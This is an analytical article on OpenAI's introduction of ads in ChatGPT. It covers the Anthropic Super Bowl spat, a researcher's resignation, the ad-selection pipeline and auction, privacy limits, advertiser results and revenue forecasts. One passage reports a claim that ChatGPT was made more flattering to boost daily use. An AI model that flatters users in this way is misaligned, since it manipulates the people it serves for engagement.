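| Label | None | Clearly marked as sponsored |
| Who recommends the product | The assistant | The advertiser |
| Sensitive topics | A man's troubled relationship with his mother | No ads near health, mental health or politics |
| How the ad is chosen | From what the user has just said | From the current conversation |

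Anthropic's films show ads embedded in the chatbot's answers, whereas OpenAI had promised to keep ads separate from answers. Only the last row of the table is much the same in both columns. The films accurately suggest that a personal question can determine which product a company promotes, although OpenAI had excluded some of the most personal topics from advertising. Its rule would cover the therapist scene only if a question about getting on with your mother counts as mental health.

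The first ads in ChatGPT appeared the day after the game, so viewers had no real ones to compare with the joke.

### Altman's reply

Altman responded on 4 February, four days before the game, in an X post that Tom's Guide printed in full. He said the commercials were funny but called them "clearly dishonest". He wrote that OpenAI's most important ad principle ruled out exactly what they showed, and that OpenAI knew its users would reject it. He accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" for using a deceptive ad to criticize deceptive ads that did not exist.

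He also defended OpenAI's business, writing that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people" while OpenAI also needed to reach billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions. He claimed that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole US. He then accused Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI. He said it blocked companies it disliked, including OpenAI, from using its coding product, and now wanted to tell other companies what their business models could be. He called Anthropic "authoritarian" and warned of "a dark path". Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, made a similar accusation: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control."

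Altman was calmer the next day on the technology talk show TBPN. In *Sam Altman Responds to Anthropic’s Attack Ads* (2026), he said that putting paid material into the model's own output would feel like a bad science fiction film. He thought it was "great for them not to do ads", since OpenAI's business was different, and he pointed out that Anthropic had left itself room to revise its decision. He conceded that Anthropic's ads had captured the parts of ChatGPT's personality that most annoyed him.

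He was largely right about the commercials. An ordinary viewer who knew that ChatGPT was about to get ads would have been misled about what they would look like. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told ABC News that the spot "really isn't intended to be about any other company". That is hard to believe, because it originally ended with "Ads are coming to AI" and appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, called the campaign an obvious jab at OpenAI.

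In Anthropic's defence, comedy exaggerates, and the films named no company or product. They also illustrate the pledge's prediction that advertising tends to expand. But they never present it as a prediction, and the original tagline said that ads were coming, not that they might get worse.

Users can reject only the ads they notice, which weakens Altman's assurance that they would reject such ads. The scene with the therapist who suddenly recommends a dating site is funny because everyone would notice the pitch. A real embedded ad would more likely be a plausible product in a sensible list, and users might never find out that somebody had paid for it. OpenAI has promised not to sell that kind of ad either, but users would then be relying on the promise rather than on their own judgment.

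Altman's charge that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people is partly fair, because Claude had no cheap plan to match Go. But Claude has a free version, which Altman didn't mention, and Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses, so it would have been more accurate to say that it sells an expensive product to businesses. Altman admitted in the same post that OpenAI sells expensive products to rich people too. He gave no figures for the comparison with Texas. Even if it is correct, it shows only that OpenAI has many more free users to pay for, not whether ads will eventually affect the answers they get.

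The accusation about control has little to do with ads. Anthropic cannot dictate OpenAI's business model by mocking it on television, though it did use the broadcast tagline to say how every AI company should behave. The TechCrunch report *Sam Altman got exceptionally testy over Claude Super Bowl ads* describes the word "authoritarian" as "misplaced, at best".

### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, made a more careful criticism. She resigned on 9 February, the day the ad test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). For two years she had helped shape how the company built and priced its models. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which DT Next also ran as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

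Hitzig worries that advertising based on what people have told ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand. She writes that people discussed their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs with it partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda. She does not think ads are immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run.

She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but worried about later ones. She wrote that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook as a precedent, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. Facebook later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had promoted as giving users more control had made private information public.

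Anthropic's pledge predicted expansion without giving a historical example, and this provides one. Facebook's broken promises are good evidence that a company under pressure from advertising can abandon its commitments, but weaker evidence that ads will move into ChatGPT's answers, because those promises were about data and voting.

Hitzig also argued that OpenAI might already be drifting from its principles. She cited reports that the company optimizes ChatGPT for daily active users, and thought it probably did so by making the model more flattering. She offered no inside evidence for this in the essay. If the reports are right, OpenAI could still be keeping its promise about time spent, because someone can visit every day for only two minutes. But users who took that promise to mean OpenAI wouldn't pursue engagement would have misunderstood it.

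She rejected the choice between restricting AI to people who can pay and accepting ads that exploit everyone else, and she proposed three alternatives.

One proposal is a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI at scale for work employees used to do would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for the public. A property platform that uses AI to generate its listings, for example, would pay it. She models this on the fund that keeps American phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas, and on the charges on electricity bills that help poorer households. These work partly because regulators make every company contribute. If OpenAI alone added a surcharge, its business customers could move to Anthropic or Google, so the proposal probably needs a law behind it.

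Another of Hitzig's proposals is to keep the ads but put their use of personal data under binding outside oversight. She wants a board of independent experts and users' representatives to decide which conversations a company may use for targeting, which policy changes count as material and what the company must tell users. She points to German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and to Meta's Oversight Board, whose content rulings bind the company. This proposal best fits her diagnosis, since she expects OpenAI to face pressure to break rules that it can currently rewrite by itself.

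Her last suggestion is to put users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in the users' interests. In the Swiss cooperative MIDATA, members store their health data and decide case by case whether researchers may use it. A similar body could stop OpenAI from using old conversations to choose ads. But it would not replace the ad revenue that pays for free access, and it might reduce that revenue by limiting targeting.

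OpenAI does not appear to have answered the essay publicly. The closest thing to a reply is in its January announcement, where Simo wrote that by building the ad platform on these principles from the start, OpenAI could "align our incentives with what people want from ChatGPT". Hitzig objects that the incentives will change as the revenue grows, while OpenAI remains the judge of whether it is following its principles. She did not present Anthropic as the solution either. She wrote that Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy, and that the most expensive subscriptions to Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini all cost at least $200 a month.

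## How do ads in ChatGPT work?

One system writes ChatGPT's answers and another chooses its ads. The ad system uses the conversation to find ads that might fit, runs an auction and shows the winning ad on a labelled card below the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the technical account of this process that OpenAI gave in October.

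In a hypothetical example, a woman on the Free plan is renovating her kitchen. Over several messages she has told ChatGPT her budget and ruled out tiles, and now she asks which worktops can take a hot pan.

### From the question to the card

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts about similar things get similar numbers. "Heat-proof kitchen counter" and "quartz worktop" have no words in common, but their embeddings would be close.
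2. The system retrieves ads that might match. It uses an index that finds approximate neighbours, meaning ads whose numbers are close to the conversation's. An approximate search is much faster than comparing the conversation with every ad, but it sometimes misses a good match.
3. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates. This can correct mistakes that a similarity search would make. An ad for tiles is close in meaning to a chat about kitchen surfaces, even though this user doesn't want tiles.
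4. Each candidate goes through checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Other filters apply targeting and policy rules, remove duplicates and pace each advertiser's budget so that it doesn't run out too early.
5. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
6. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or has arrived too late to display.
7. The card appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction that another model has written.

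The card shows the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and a picture, and it links to the advertiser's site.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the language model as an "orchestrator" that also runs the auctions. According to EconoTimes, an auction tool, not the model, sets the placement and the price. Both accounts can be right if the model starts the auction but doesn't decide the outcome.

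### The auction

OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the process for choosing ads as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The auction considers how well each ad fits the conversation as well as how much the advertiser bid. The winner pays only as much as it needed to beat the runner-up.

OpenAI has not published its exact scoring formula. The simplest version would multiply each bid by a relevance score between 0 and 1. The figures below are invented and use that version.

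| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worktop maker | $4.00 | 0.9 | 3.60 |
| DIY chain | $5.00 | 0.6 | 3.00 |
| Cookware shop | $4.50 | 0.4 | 1.80 |

The worktop maker wins although it bid the least. It needed a bid of about $3.33 to match the DIY chain's score (3.00 divided by 0.9), so it pays about $3.33 if the user clicks. Without the relevance weighting, the DIY chain would have won and paid $4.50.

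Under this formula, the DIY chain could win by bidding more than $6, even though its ad fits the conversation less well. But in its February post, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat, and it didn't mention bids.

Relevance also affects OpenAI's revenue. When advertisers pay per click, an ad that nobody clicks earns nothing, however high the bid. According to the help page, the system selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes" and is meant to maximize value for both advertisers and users. Those two goals often coincide, but the page doesn't explain what happens when they conflict.

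Advertisers can influence the matching with context hints, which are short descriptions of the conversations, topics or keywords that suit their products. The worktop maker might write "choosing kitchen surfaces". Unlike keywords in search advertising, hints don't require an exact match, and they don't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation.

Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks, and OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. They can also have the system look for people who are likely to buy or sign up. If they choose to be billed by click under that option, they pay for every valid click, even if it doesn't lead to a sale.

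### Does the separation guarantee independent answers?

The services, models and code that select ads are separate from those that write the answer, so a slow or failed ad selection doesn't delay the answer. In the kitchen example, the user would still read about worktops but would see no ad card.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, ChatGPT can write its answer without access to the auction's result. OpenAI said on its podcast in February, according to a summary by Stellar Moments, that the model writing the answer has no information about which ad is on the screen and will say so if a user asks about the ad. But users can press a button to ask ChatGPT about an ad, which works like pasting a link into the conversation, and the ad's content then affects the reply.

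This separation doesn't prove that answers are independent of ads, because ad revenue could still influence training. A model trained to suggest products more often would give answers that suit advertisers, even if it ran on servers with no connection to the ad auction. Nothing in the technical account suggests that OpenAI trains its models this way.

Asad Awan, who works on advertising at OpenAI, gave a broader assurance in May. He told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model" of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If "influence" includes training, his assurance would cover that too, but the design of the ad system is not evidence that ads have no influence on training.

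Outsiders can check little of this directly, because they see only what reaches the user's device. AI Beat (2026) inspected that traffic in April and found that ads arrived in the same data stream as the answer. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since a company can combine the output of two separate systems just before sending it. But outsiders can't tell from the traffic how separate the systems are.

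### What OpenAI uses and what advertisers receive

The ad system always uses the current conversation to choose ads. If ad personalization is on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from earlier conversations. OpenAI also considers which ads a person has clicked or hidden. The mix of information used depends on the user's country and settings. According to i-SCOOP, the topic of the current question is the strongest signal.

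Turning personalization off therefore doesn't turn ads off. Someone who asks about worktops can still see an ad for them, but a chat they had last month about a new baby should no longer affect which ad appears. Users can also dismiss an ad, ask why they are seeing it and look through the ads they have seen.

Advertisers receive only totals from OpenAI, not chats, memories or personal details. The totals cover views, clicks, the amount spent, the average price and the number of conversions, which are actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases or sign-ups.

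An advertiser can still learn something about a conversation from a click, without reading the chat. For example, a shop that sells kitchens for wheelchair users could write a context hint about adapting a kitchen and give that ad its own web link to count the visitors. Anyone who arrives through the link has probably been discussing the subject with ChatGPT, though the shop can't be certain because hints don't control exactly where an ad appears. If the visitor buys something, the shop also learns their name and address. In February, OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting.

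Advertisers also send data to OpenAI. In spring OpenAI introduced two tools for tracking what people do after they click an ad. One is a pixel, a piece of code that an advertiser puts on its website. The other is the Conversions API, which lets the advertiser's servers report purchases and other actions. AdExchanger reported that the API could also track smaller steps, such as adding a product to a cart.

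OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) says that these signals help the company show more relevant ads. They also let OpenAI, which already has the conversation, learn whether it ended in a purchase. AI Beat found that clicking an ad stores a tracking cookie regardless of any consent process, and that users could avoid this tracking only by not clicking.

By August, advertisers could also use "custom audiences". In online advertising, the term usually means groups built from an advertiser's own data, such as a list of past customers.

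OpenAI's privacy principle, which keeps conversations from advertisers, is compatible with all of this. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), John Battelle, who writes about the technology business, criticized the principle as a promise not to sell people's data that still lets OpenAI "lease" the data in bulk and aim ads at individuals. "Lease" is unfair if it suggests that advertisers see the conversations, but OpenAI does aim ads at individuals whenever personalization is on.

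### Where ads should not appear

OpenAI doesn't allow ads near sensitive or regulated topics, such as health. Applying this rule depends on recognizing those topics in ordinary conversation, which people don't sort by topic. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how a language model could recognize them reliably across billions of highly personal questions.

Suppose the user renovating her kitchen mentions that her father is moving in after a stroke and can't reach the high cupboards. The conversation is now about both health and cupboards. A strict system would show no ads from then on, not even one for lower cupboards that she might have welcomed. A looser one would keep showing ads and might use her father's illness to choose them. OpenAI's help page doesn't say which approach its system would take, and gives no error rate.

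One of the advertisers is WeightWatchers, whose business is close to what the rule restricts. The rule would allow an ad for a weight-loss programme under a request for low-calorie recipes, but presumably not under a question about diabetes. Many conversations about weight fall between these two cases.

The same safeguards protect advertisers, who don't want their names beside something offensive. Eligible advertisers can also supply "negative phrases" to keep their ads away from subjects that conflict with their own policies.

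### The ad-free free option

Free users who switch off ads get fewer messages a day and may also lose some features, according to TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT’s ad-free option so you don’t have to*, which called OpenAI evasive about the details. Without a published message limit, users can't compare the two versions until they try the ad-free one.

The lower limit could matter a lot to the woman planning her kitchen, because she might run out of messages halfway through comparing worktops. Advertisers also most want to reach users like her, who have a budget and are about to spend it. The users who lose most by opting out will therefore often be those whose conversations are worth most to OpenAI.

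The option is better than none, and it is unusual, since many free services funded by ads offer no way to remove them without paying. It also gives OpenAI a measure of how much people dislike ads, because those who choose it accept a worse service to avoid them. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published what share of users choose it.

### From a US test to 89 countries

At first only large advertisers could take part. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, put the launch price at $60 per thousand views with a minimum commitment of $200,000, enough to buy about 3.3 million views. By April OpenAI had cut the minimum to between $30,000 and $50,000 a month, according to TokenFeed.

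On 5 May OpenAI began rolling out Ads Manager, a self-service website where businesses set budgets, place bids and upload ads. Digital Applied reported that OpenAI had dropped the minimum spend by then. In June, Digital Applied put the price of a thousand views at roughly $25 to $60.

In May, OpenAI also began letting advertisers pay by the click. Advertisers that pay per view bear the risk that few people will click. At $60 per thousand views, an advertiser pays $6 a click if those views bring ten clicks, and $30 a click if they bring two. At $4 a click, the advertiser would owe $40 for ten clicks and $8 for two, so OpenAI earns less from a dull or badly matched ad. Awan told AdExchanger that this would give OpenAI an incentive to improve its matching. By the end of August, according to OpenAI, most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at results such as sales.

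Other companies now help sell the ads. OpenAI worked with large agency groups such as WPP and Publicis, and with advertising software companies such as Criteo. In September, Amazon began a US pilot that let businesses using its ad-buying software place ads in ChatGPT, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Amazon starts selling ads inside ChatGPT to its own advertisers*.

By early November, OpenAI had also signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software connects ad buyers with websites that have space to sell. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cited three people familiar with the deals. If the headline is right, OpenAI had more ad space than suitable ads to fill it. Advertisers can set budgets, bids and ads through either company, but OpenAI still decides which ads appear and where, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic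 as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026).

The ad program expanded abroad fastest in autumn. OpenAI counted more than 40 countries at the end of August. Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026) counted 63 on 24 September, and OpenAI said the program had reached 89 by 22 October.

The ads themselves changed too. The first format was a headline, a description, a picture and a link. OpenAI has since added or begun testing several others:

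- Shopping ads: these show prices and customer reviews, and Digiday reported that three or four might fit side by side. Retailers can also connect a product catalogue and have OpenAI generate the ads from it, as described in Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT*.
- Sponsored Agents: after clicking an ad, a user can chat with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced the test in September.
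- Ads during image generation: OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a larger visual ad that appears while ChatGPT is making a picture. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, described this as bringing advertising to the processing time between prompts.
- Automatic changes: OpenAI can rewrite an advertiser's headline, resize its images, translate its text or change the page that the ad links to, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

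All of these ads are still separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Sponsored Agents come closest to mixing the two. In January OpenAI showed a mock-up of an ad that people could question, and in September it tested the idea as a product with some US advertisers. Choi (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reported that the agent's chat is clearly labelled as an ad and kept separate from both ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier conversation.

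The kitchen planner could therefore ask ChatGPT which worktop resists heat, then click the card and ask the worktop maker's agent the same question. She would get two fluent replies in the same app, one of them from a seller. The label shows her which is which when the chat opens, but she may think about it less by the tenth message.

OpenAI left room for these changes in its February post, where it said it would add formats and "build new ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT". Battelle quoted that passage the next day and called it a "wide open hole". He thought the first ads looked harmless, as Google's and Facebook's had, but expected them to become far more sophisticated over the next few years.

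### Do the ads work for advertisers?

In late August, several agencies wrote on LinkedIn that they were not seeing good results from ChatGPT's ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI announced its billion-dollar ad run rate. These claims can both be true because the run rate measures advertisers' spending, not their results.

Part of the difficulty was that there was no established price for ChatGPT users' attention. One critic told Digiday that "advertisers don't know what a ChatGPT user is worth", and thought that OpenAI didn't know either. By contrast, when Google began selling search ads, advertisers could already see how many people searched for what.

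Advertisers also have limited control over where their ads appear and get limited information afterwards. TokenFeed reported complaints that OpenAI's topic tags were too broad and that there was no fixed page to inspect, because ChatGPT writes a new answer each time. One agency pointed out that the same question could produce a thousand different answers. A worktop maker's ad might appear below praise for quartz in one chat and a warning about it in the next, and the reports the company receives would not show the difference.

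Some complaints are more mundane. In August OpenAI let advertisers exclude its iPhone app, its Android app or its website, but its reports still divided results into only two device groups, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT Ads gains 3-platform targeting as reporting stays at 2 buckets* (2026). Advertisers therefore couldn't see clearly which of the three to exclude. Anthony Higman, founder of the ad agency Adsquire, found that accepting a single ad suggested by OpenAI sent every ad in the group back for review, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds Overview Tab, Suggested Ad Drafts, and Refreshed Ad Card Format*. MediaPost suggested that the automatic changes to headlines and links may unsettle advertisers who don't want OpenAI to edit their ads.

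Some advertisers have had better results. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, and a technology partner that found more than 80% of the visitors from its ChatGPT ads were new customers. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less to gain a customer through ChatGPT than through search ads, according to data from the measurement company DV Rockerbox (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI to test ads during ChatGPT image generation in US this month*).

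These are individual successes, and OpenAI chose two of them. The threefold return also presumably compares ad spending with sales, not profit. At that return, a shop that keeps 30 cents of every dollar in sales after paying for its goods would earn 90 cents for each dollar it spent on ads, and so lose 10 cents.

The WeightWatchers figure is more useful because it compares two kinds of advertising for the same company, but it doesn't show how many of those customers would have joined without seeing the ad. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a diet plan is already interested in losing weight and might have found WeightWatchers anyway. To measure the ads' effect, an advertiser would have to withhold them from a random group of users and compare how many people in each group joined.

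OpenAI responded in October by announcing further partnerships to measure ad results. Rijo reported that DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check where ads appear, were preparing pilots. Their work could address the complaint that advertisers can't see what their ads appear beside, but the companies will have to avoid giving advertisers the conversations that OpenAI has promised to keep private.

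## Can ChatGPT advertising reach $100 billion a year by 2030?

ChatGPT advertising will probably not reach $100 billion a year by 2030, judging by its first ten months. OpenAI's ad business has grown faster than Google's or Facebook's did at the same age, but it will bring in well under half of what the company told investors to expect for 2026. The forecast for 2027 is more than four times the 2026 forecast.

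Axios published the forecast in April. Its source was one person familiar with OpenAI's recent presentations to investors.

| Year | Forecast ad revenue | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 |

Ad revenue would have to grow 40-fold in four years, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. The required growth rate falls each year, but the revenue OpenAI has to add annually rises from $8.5 billion in 2027 to $47 billion in 2030.

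The Information reported nearly the same forecast, with $2.4 billion for 2026, $11 billion for 2027 and $102 billion for 2030. Because two outlets reported such similar figures, OpenAI probably did show them to investors. Other outlets attributed the numbers to outside analysts. PPC Land (2026) credited $2.4 billion and $102 billion to the bank Barclays, and Digiday credited $25 billion, $53 billion and $102 billion to the research firm Enders Analysis. Independent models are unlikely to produce identical totals, so Barclays and Enders were probably working from OpenAI's figures, and their versions add little support for the forecast.

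OpenAI had been selling ads for about two months when the forecast came out, and it had to prepare for a possible stock market listing. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, advised the company to stop giving investors long-range revenue forecasts because nobody could take a figure for 2030 seriously. He recalled that Jim Chanos, an analyst known for his scepticism, had said OpenAI's projections were maybe "just guesses".

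According to Peers, OpenAI expects total revenue of $284 billion in 2030, compared with $13 billion in 2025. Ads would supply $100 billion, or about 35%, of that. The rest of the business would have to bring in $184 billion, more than five times the $35 billion that OpenAI projects for the whole company in 2026.

### What each user would have to bring in

OpenAI assumed that its products would have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. Dividing $100 billion by 2.75 billion gives about $36 per weekly user per year.

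ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users at the end of August, and before the holidays its ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year, or roughly $2 per user. To reach the forecast of $100 billion a year by 2030, OpenAI would need about 2.75 times as many users and about 18 times as much ad revenue from each of them. The growth in users is the easier part. It requires growth of a little under 30% a year and would give OpenAI about as many users as Facebook or Instagram, according to *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets* (cafetechinenglish, 2026).

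Other companies already earn more than $36 per user. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about $196 billion from ads in 2025, when roughly 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day. That is about $55 per daily user, though less per weekly user, since more people use the apps in a week than in a day. Google's ad businesses earned about $77 billion in the first quarter of 2026, based on figures in PPC Land, a pace of $309 billion a year. Even if 5 billion people saw those ads, Google would earn about $62 a year from each.

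So $36 per user is plausible for a mature advertising company. But Google and Meta had far longer to reach theirs, and OpenAI's average includes people who see no ads. If one user in ten saw no ads, the other nine would have to bring in about $40 each. People who pay to avoid ads are also likely to be better off than average, and advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend.

The number of ads this would take depends on their price. OpenAI's price per thousand views, or CPM, fell from $60 at launch to $25 within weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). The market research firm EMARKETER expects it to fall to about $15 by 2030, according to PPC Land.

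| Price per thousand views | Ads per weekly user per week needed for $100 billion |
|---|---|
| $60 | 12 |
| $25 | 28 |
| $15 | 47 |

At $25, the pre-holiday pace of $2 billion a year would mean about one and a half ads per user per week. This is a rough estimate because most advertisers now pay for clicks or sales instead of views. Still, 28 ads a week is an average of four a day for every user, and daily users would have to see more because someone who opens ChatGPT once a week could not see that many.

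OpenAI could also earn more from each ad view. In spring, some advertisers told the trade publication Adweek that fewer than 1% of views led to a click, according to cafetechinenglish. When advertisers pay by the click, doubling that rate would raise revenue as much as doubling the number of ads, and would annoy users less.

### How much will ads bring in during 2026?

OpenAI has given run rates for its ad business but does not seem to have published its actual ad revenue for any period. The run rates are enough for a rough estimate of the year's total.

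ChatGPT ads started on 9 February with no revenue. On 26 March an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that their annualized revenue had passed $100 million. It reached $1 billion by 31 August, $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The table is based on the assumptions that annualized revenue rose in a straight line between those points up to the holidays, that "before the holidays" means 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, and that the Cyber Monday rate lasts until the end of December.

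| Period in 2026 | Days | Average annualized pace | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 26 March | 45 | $50 million | $6 million |
| 26 March to 31 August | 158 | $550 million | $238 million |
| 31 August to 25 November | 86 | $1.5 billion | $353 million |
| 25 November to 31 December | 36 | $3 billion | $296 million |
| Total | 325 | | About $0.9 billion |

Each estimate is the average pace multiplied by the number of days and divided by 365. In the second row, for example, the average of $100 million and $1 billion is $550 million, and 158 days at that pace bring in $238 million.

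This estimate makes a generous assumption about December. If spending drops back to the $2 billion pace after Cyber Monday, the total falls to about $0.8 billion. If growth also compounded between the known points, the pace would have stayed low for longer before each milestone, and the total could be a little over $0.7 billion.

Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) estimated that ads brought in about $330 million by the end of August, compared with the $244 million estimated here. Digiday assumed that revenue climbed steadily to the $1 billion run rate in August. Its result matches a climb that begins on 1 January, but the ads didn't start until February and were bringing in only about $8 million a month in late March. Using Digiday's figure would raise the total for 2026 to almost $1 billion.

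PPC Land's estimate of $11.5 million in revenue for the first six weeks also seems too high. OpenAI would have earned that much if it had brought in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year for all six weeks, but it reached that rate only at the end.

In all these versions, OpenAI falls far short of $2.5 billion. By 25 November it had probably earned about $600 million from ads. To earn the remaining $1.9 billion by 31 December, its ads would have to bring in money at a rate of about $19 billion a year, more than six times the pace after Cyber Monday.

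Nate Elliott, EMARKETER's principal analyst for AI in marketing and commerce, predicted this when OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI had built its ad business "with amazing speed" but that the $2.5 billion target was still "all but impossible". It also suggested that holiday spending might bring the target closer.

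The $3 billion run rate doesn't meet the target either, because Axios reported the $2.5 billion as revenue for the whole year.

OpenAI's latest figures come from Sarah Friar's early-December remarks about the holidays. A company spokesperson told Forlini on 4 December that advertising was "scaling rapidly" but apparently gave no number.

### EMARKETER's much lower forecast

In June, EMARKETER forecast that standalone chatbots in the US, including ChatGPT, would together earn less than $1 billion from ads in 2026 and $5.41 billion in 2030. The following month, EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ad revenues may fall 90% short of OpenAI’s 2030 target* compared the firm's estimate with OpenAI's forecast.

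Elliott's forecast, which PPC Land describes most fully, covers US spending on every kind of ad in or beside AI content. He expected this spending to grow from $32.03 billion in 2026 to $68.25 billion in 2030. The largest category is ordinary search ads that appear beside AI-written summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews. These ads would get more than 80% of the money in 2026 and still get most of it in 2030. Another category is ads in a search engine's conversational mode, such as Google's AI Mode. Standalone chatbots are the smallest category and would get about 8% of the money in 2030.

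Elliott expects most people to use AI mainly through Google Search and its related tools, so most of the ad space would be there. He also thinks a chatbot has room for fewer ads than a page of search results. Chatbots would have to put an ad in nearly every commercial answer to earn even the modest sums he forecasts, and he expects the price of those ads to keep falling.

EMARKETER's forecast of $5.41 billion covers only US revenue, while OpenAI's $100 billion figure is worldwide. EMARKETER acknowledged this and added that the US is OpenAI's largest market. The forecast is about 95% below $100 billion, but EMARKETER's headline used "90% short". The 90% fits a comparison Elliott made on LinkedIn, where he wrote that OpenAI expects about $50 billion of its 2030 ad revenue to come from the US, and that the whole US market for chatbot ads will be a tenth of that. This comparison is fairer, but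 it depends on OpenAI expecting half its ad revenue from the US, and the forecast that Axios reported had no such breakdown.

EMARKETER's forecast covers only OpenAI's US revenue, as Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s ad strategy faces a major reality check* pointed out. At that figure, OpenAI would need almost $95 billion from other countries to reach $100 billion. No American internet company earns close to 95% of its ad revenue abroad, so if EMARKETER is roughly right about the US, OpenAI's forecast is wrong.

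EMARKETER's estimate for 2026 looks sound so far. If ChatGPT's ads bring in about $0.9 billion worldwide, they will bring in less in the US, and ChatGPT would have to leave its competitors very little of the market before the total passed $1 billion.

EMARKETER's estimate that all chatbots will earn $5.41 billion from US ads in 2030 looks too low. If two thirds of OpenAI's pre-holiday run rate came from the US, ChatGPT's ads were earning about $1.3 billion a year there, a quarter of that total. They would need to grow by only about 40% a year to reach $5.41 billion by themselves, and their run rate had doubled in a single autumn. Elliott made his forecast when the latest public run rate was $100 million, and EMARKETER was still using the same 2030 figure after the rate had risen tenfold.

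### Is a ChatGPT conversation worth as much as a search?

The two forecasts differ so widely mainly because OpenAI and Elliott disagree about what people do in ChatGPT.

In its August announcement, OpenAI said that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing business software, planning a renovation or looking for a job, and explain their priorities and limits. Axios made the same point in favour of the forecast. Meta and Google have to infer much of what people want, whereas chatbot users often say it outright. A search for "running shoes" reveals an interest, but someone who tells ChatGPT that they have flat feet, a marathon in April and $120 to spend has nearly specified which shoes to buy.

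Elliott argues that most conversations are nothing like that. "Search monetized because users were already in commercial retrieval mode," he wrote, meaning they were looking for something to buy. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a piece of code or draft an email isn't looking for a product, so an ad beside the reply is an interruption.

Both descriptions are true of some conversations, so the answer depends on how many conversations have commercial value. EMARKETER expects revenue per query in conversational search to rise from $0.002 in 2026 to as much as $0.041, according to Digiday. To bring in $36 a year, a user would have to ask about 350 questions a week at the lower rate, but only about 17 a week, or two or three a day, at the higher one.

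OpenAI's forecast would be within reach if every ChatGPT question were worth $0.041. But if only one question in ten had any commercial value, a user would have to ask about 170 a week to bring in the same revenue, and few people do. OpenAI has not published the share of conversations in which it can sell an ad. Its autumn deals to fill unused ad space suggest that, for now, it is short of ads rather than conversations, which it can fix by recruiting advertisers.

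### Google's and Facebook's early growth

OpenAI's first year of selling ads compares well with the early years of Google and Facebook, the two largest online advertising companies. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, estimated that OpenAI would earn $500 million in its first full year of ad sales. After adjusting for inflation, he put Google's revenue from the first year of AdWords, its system for selling search ads, at $169 million. Facebook earned $80 million in the first year after it launched ads in its News Feed.

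OpenAI had an advantage, though, because ChatGPT was more than three years old and already had hundreds of millions of users when its first ad appeared. Google and Facebook were much smaller when they started selling ads, so part of their later growth came from new users.

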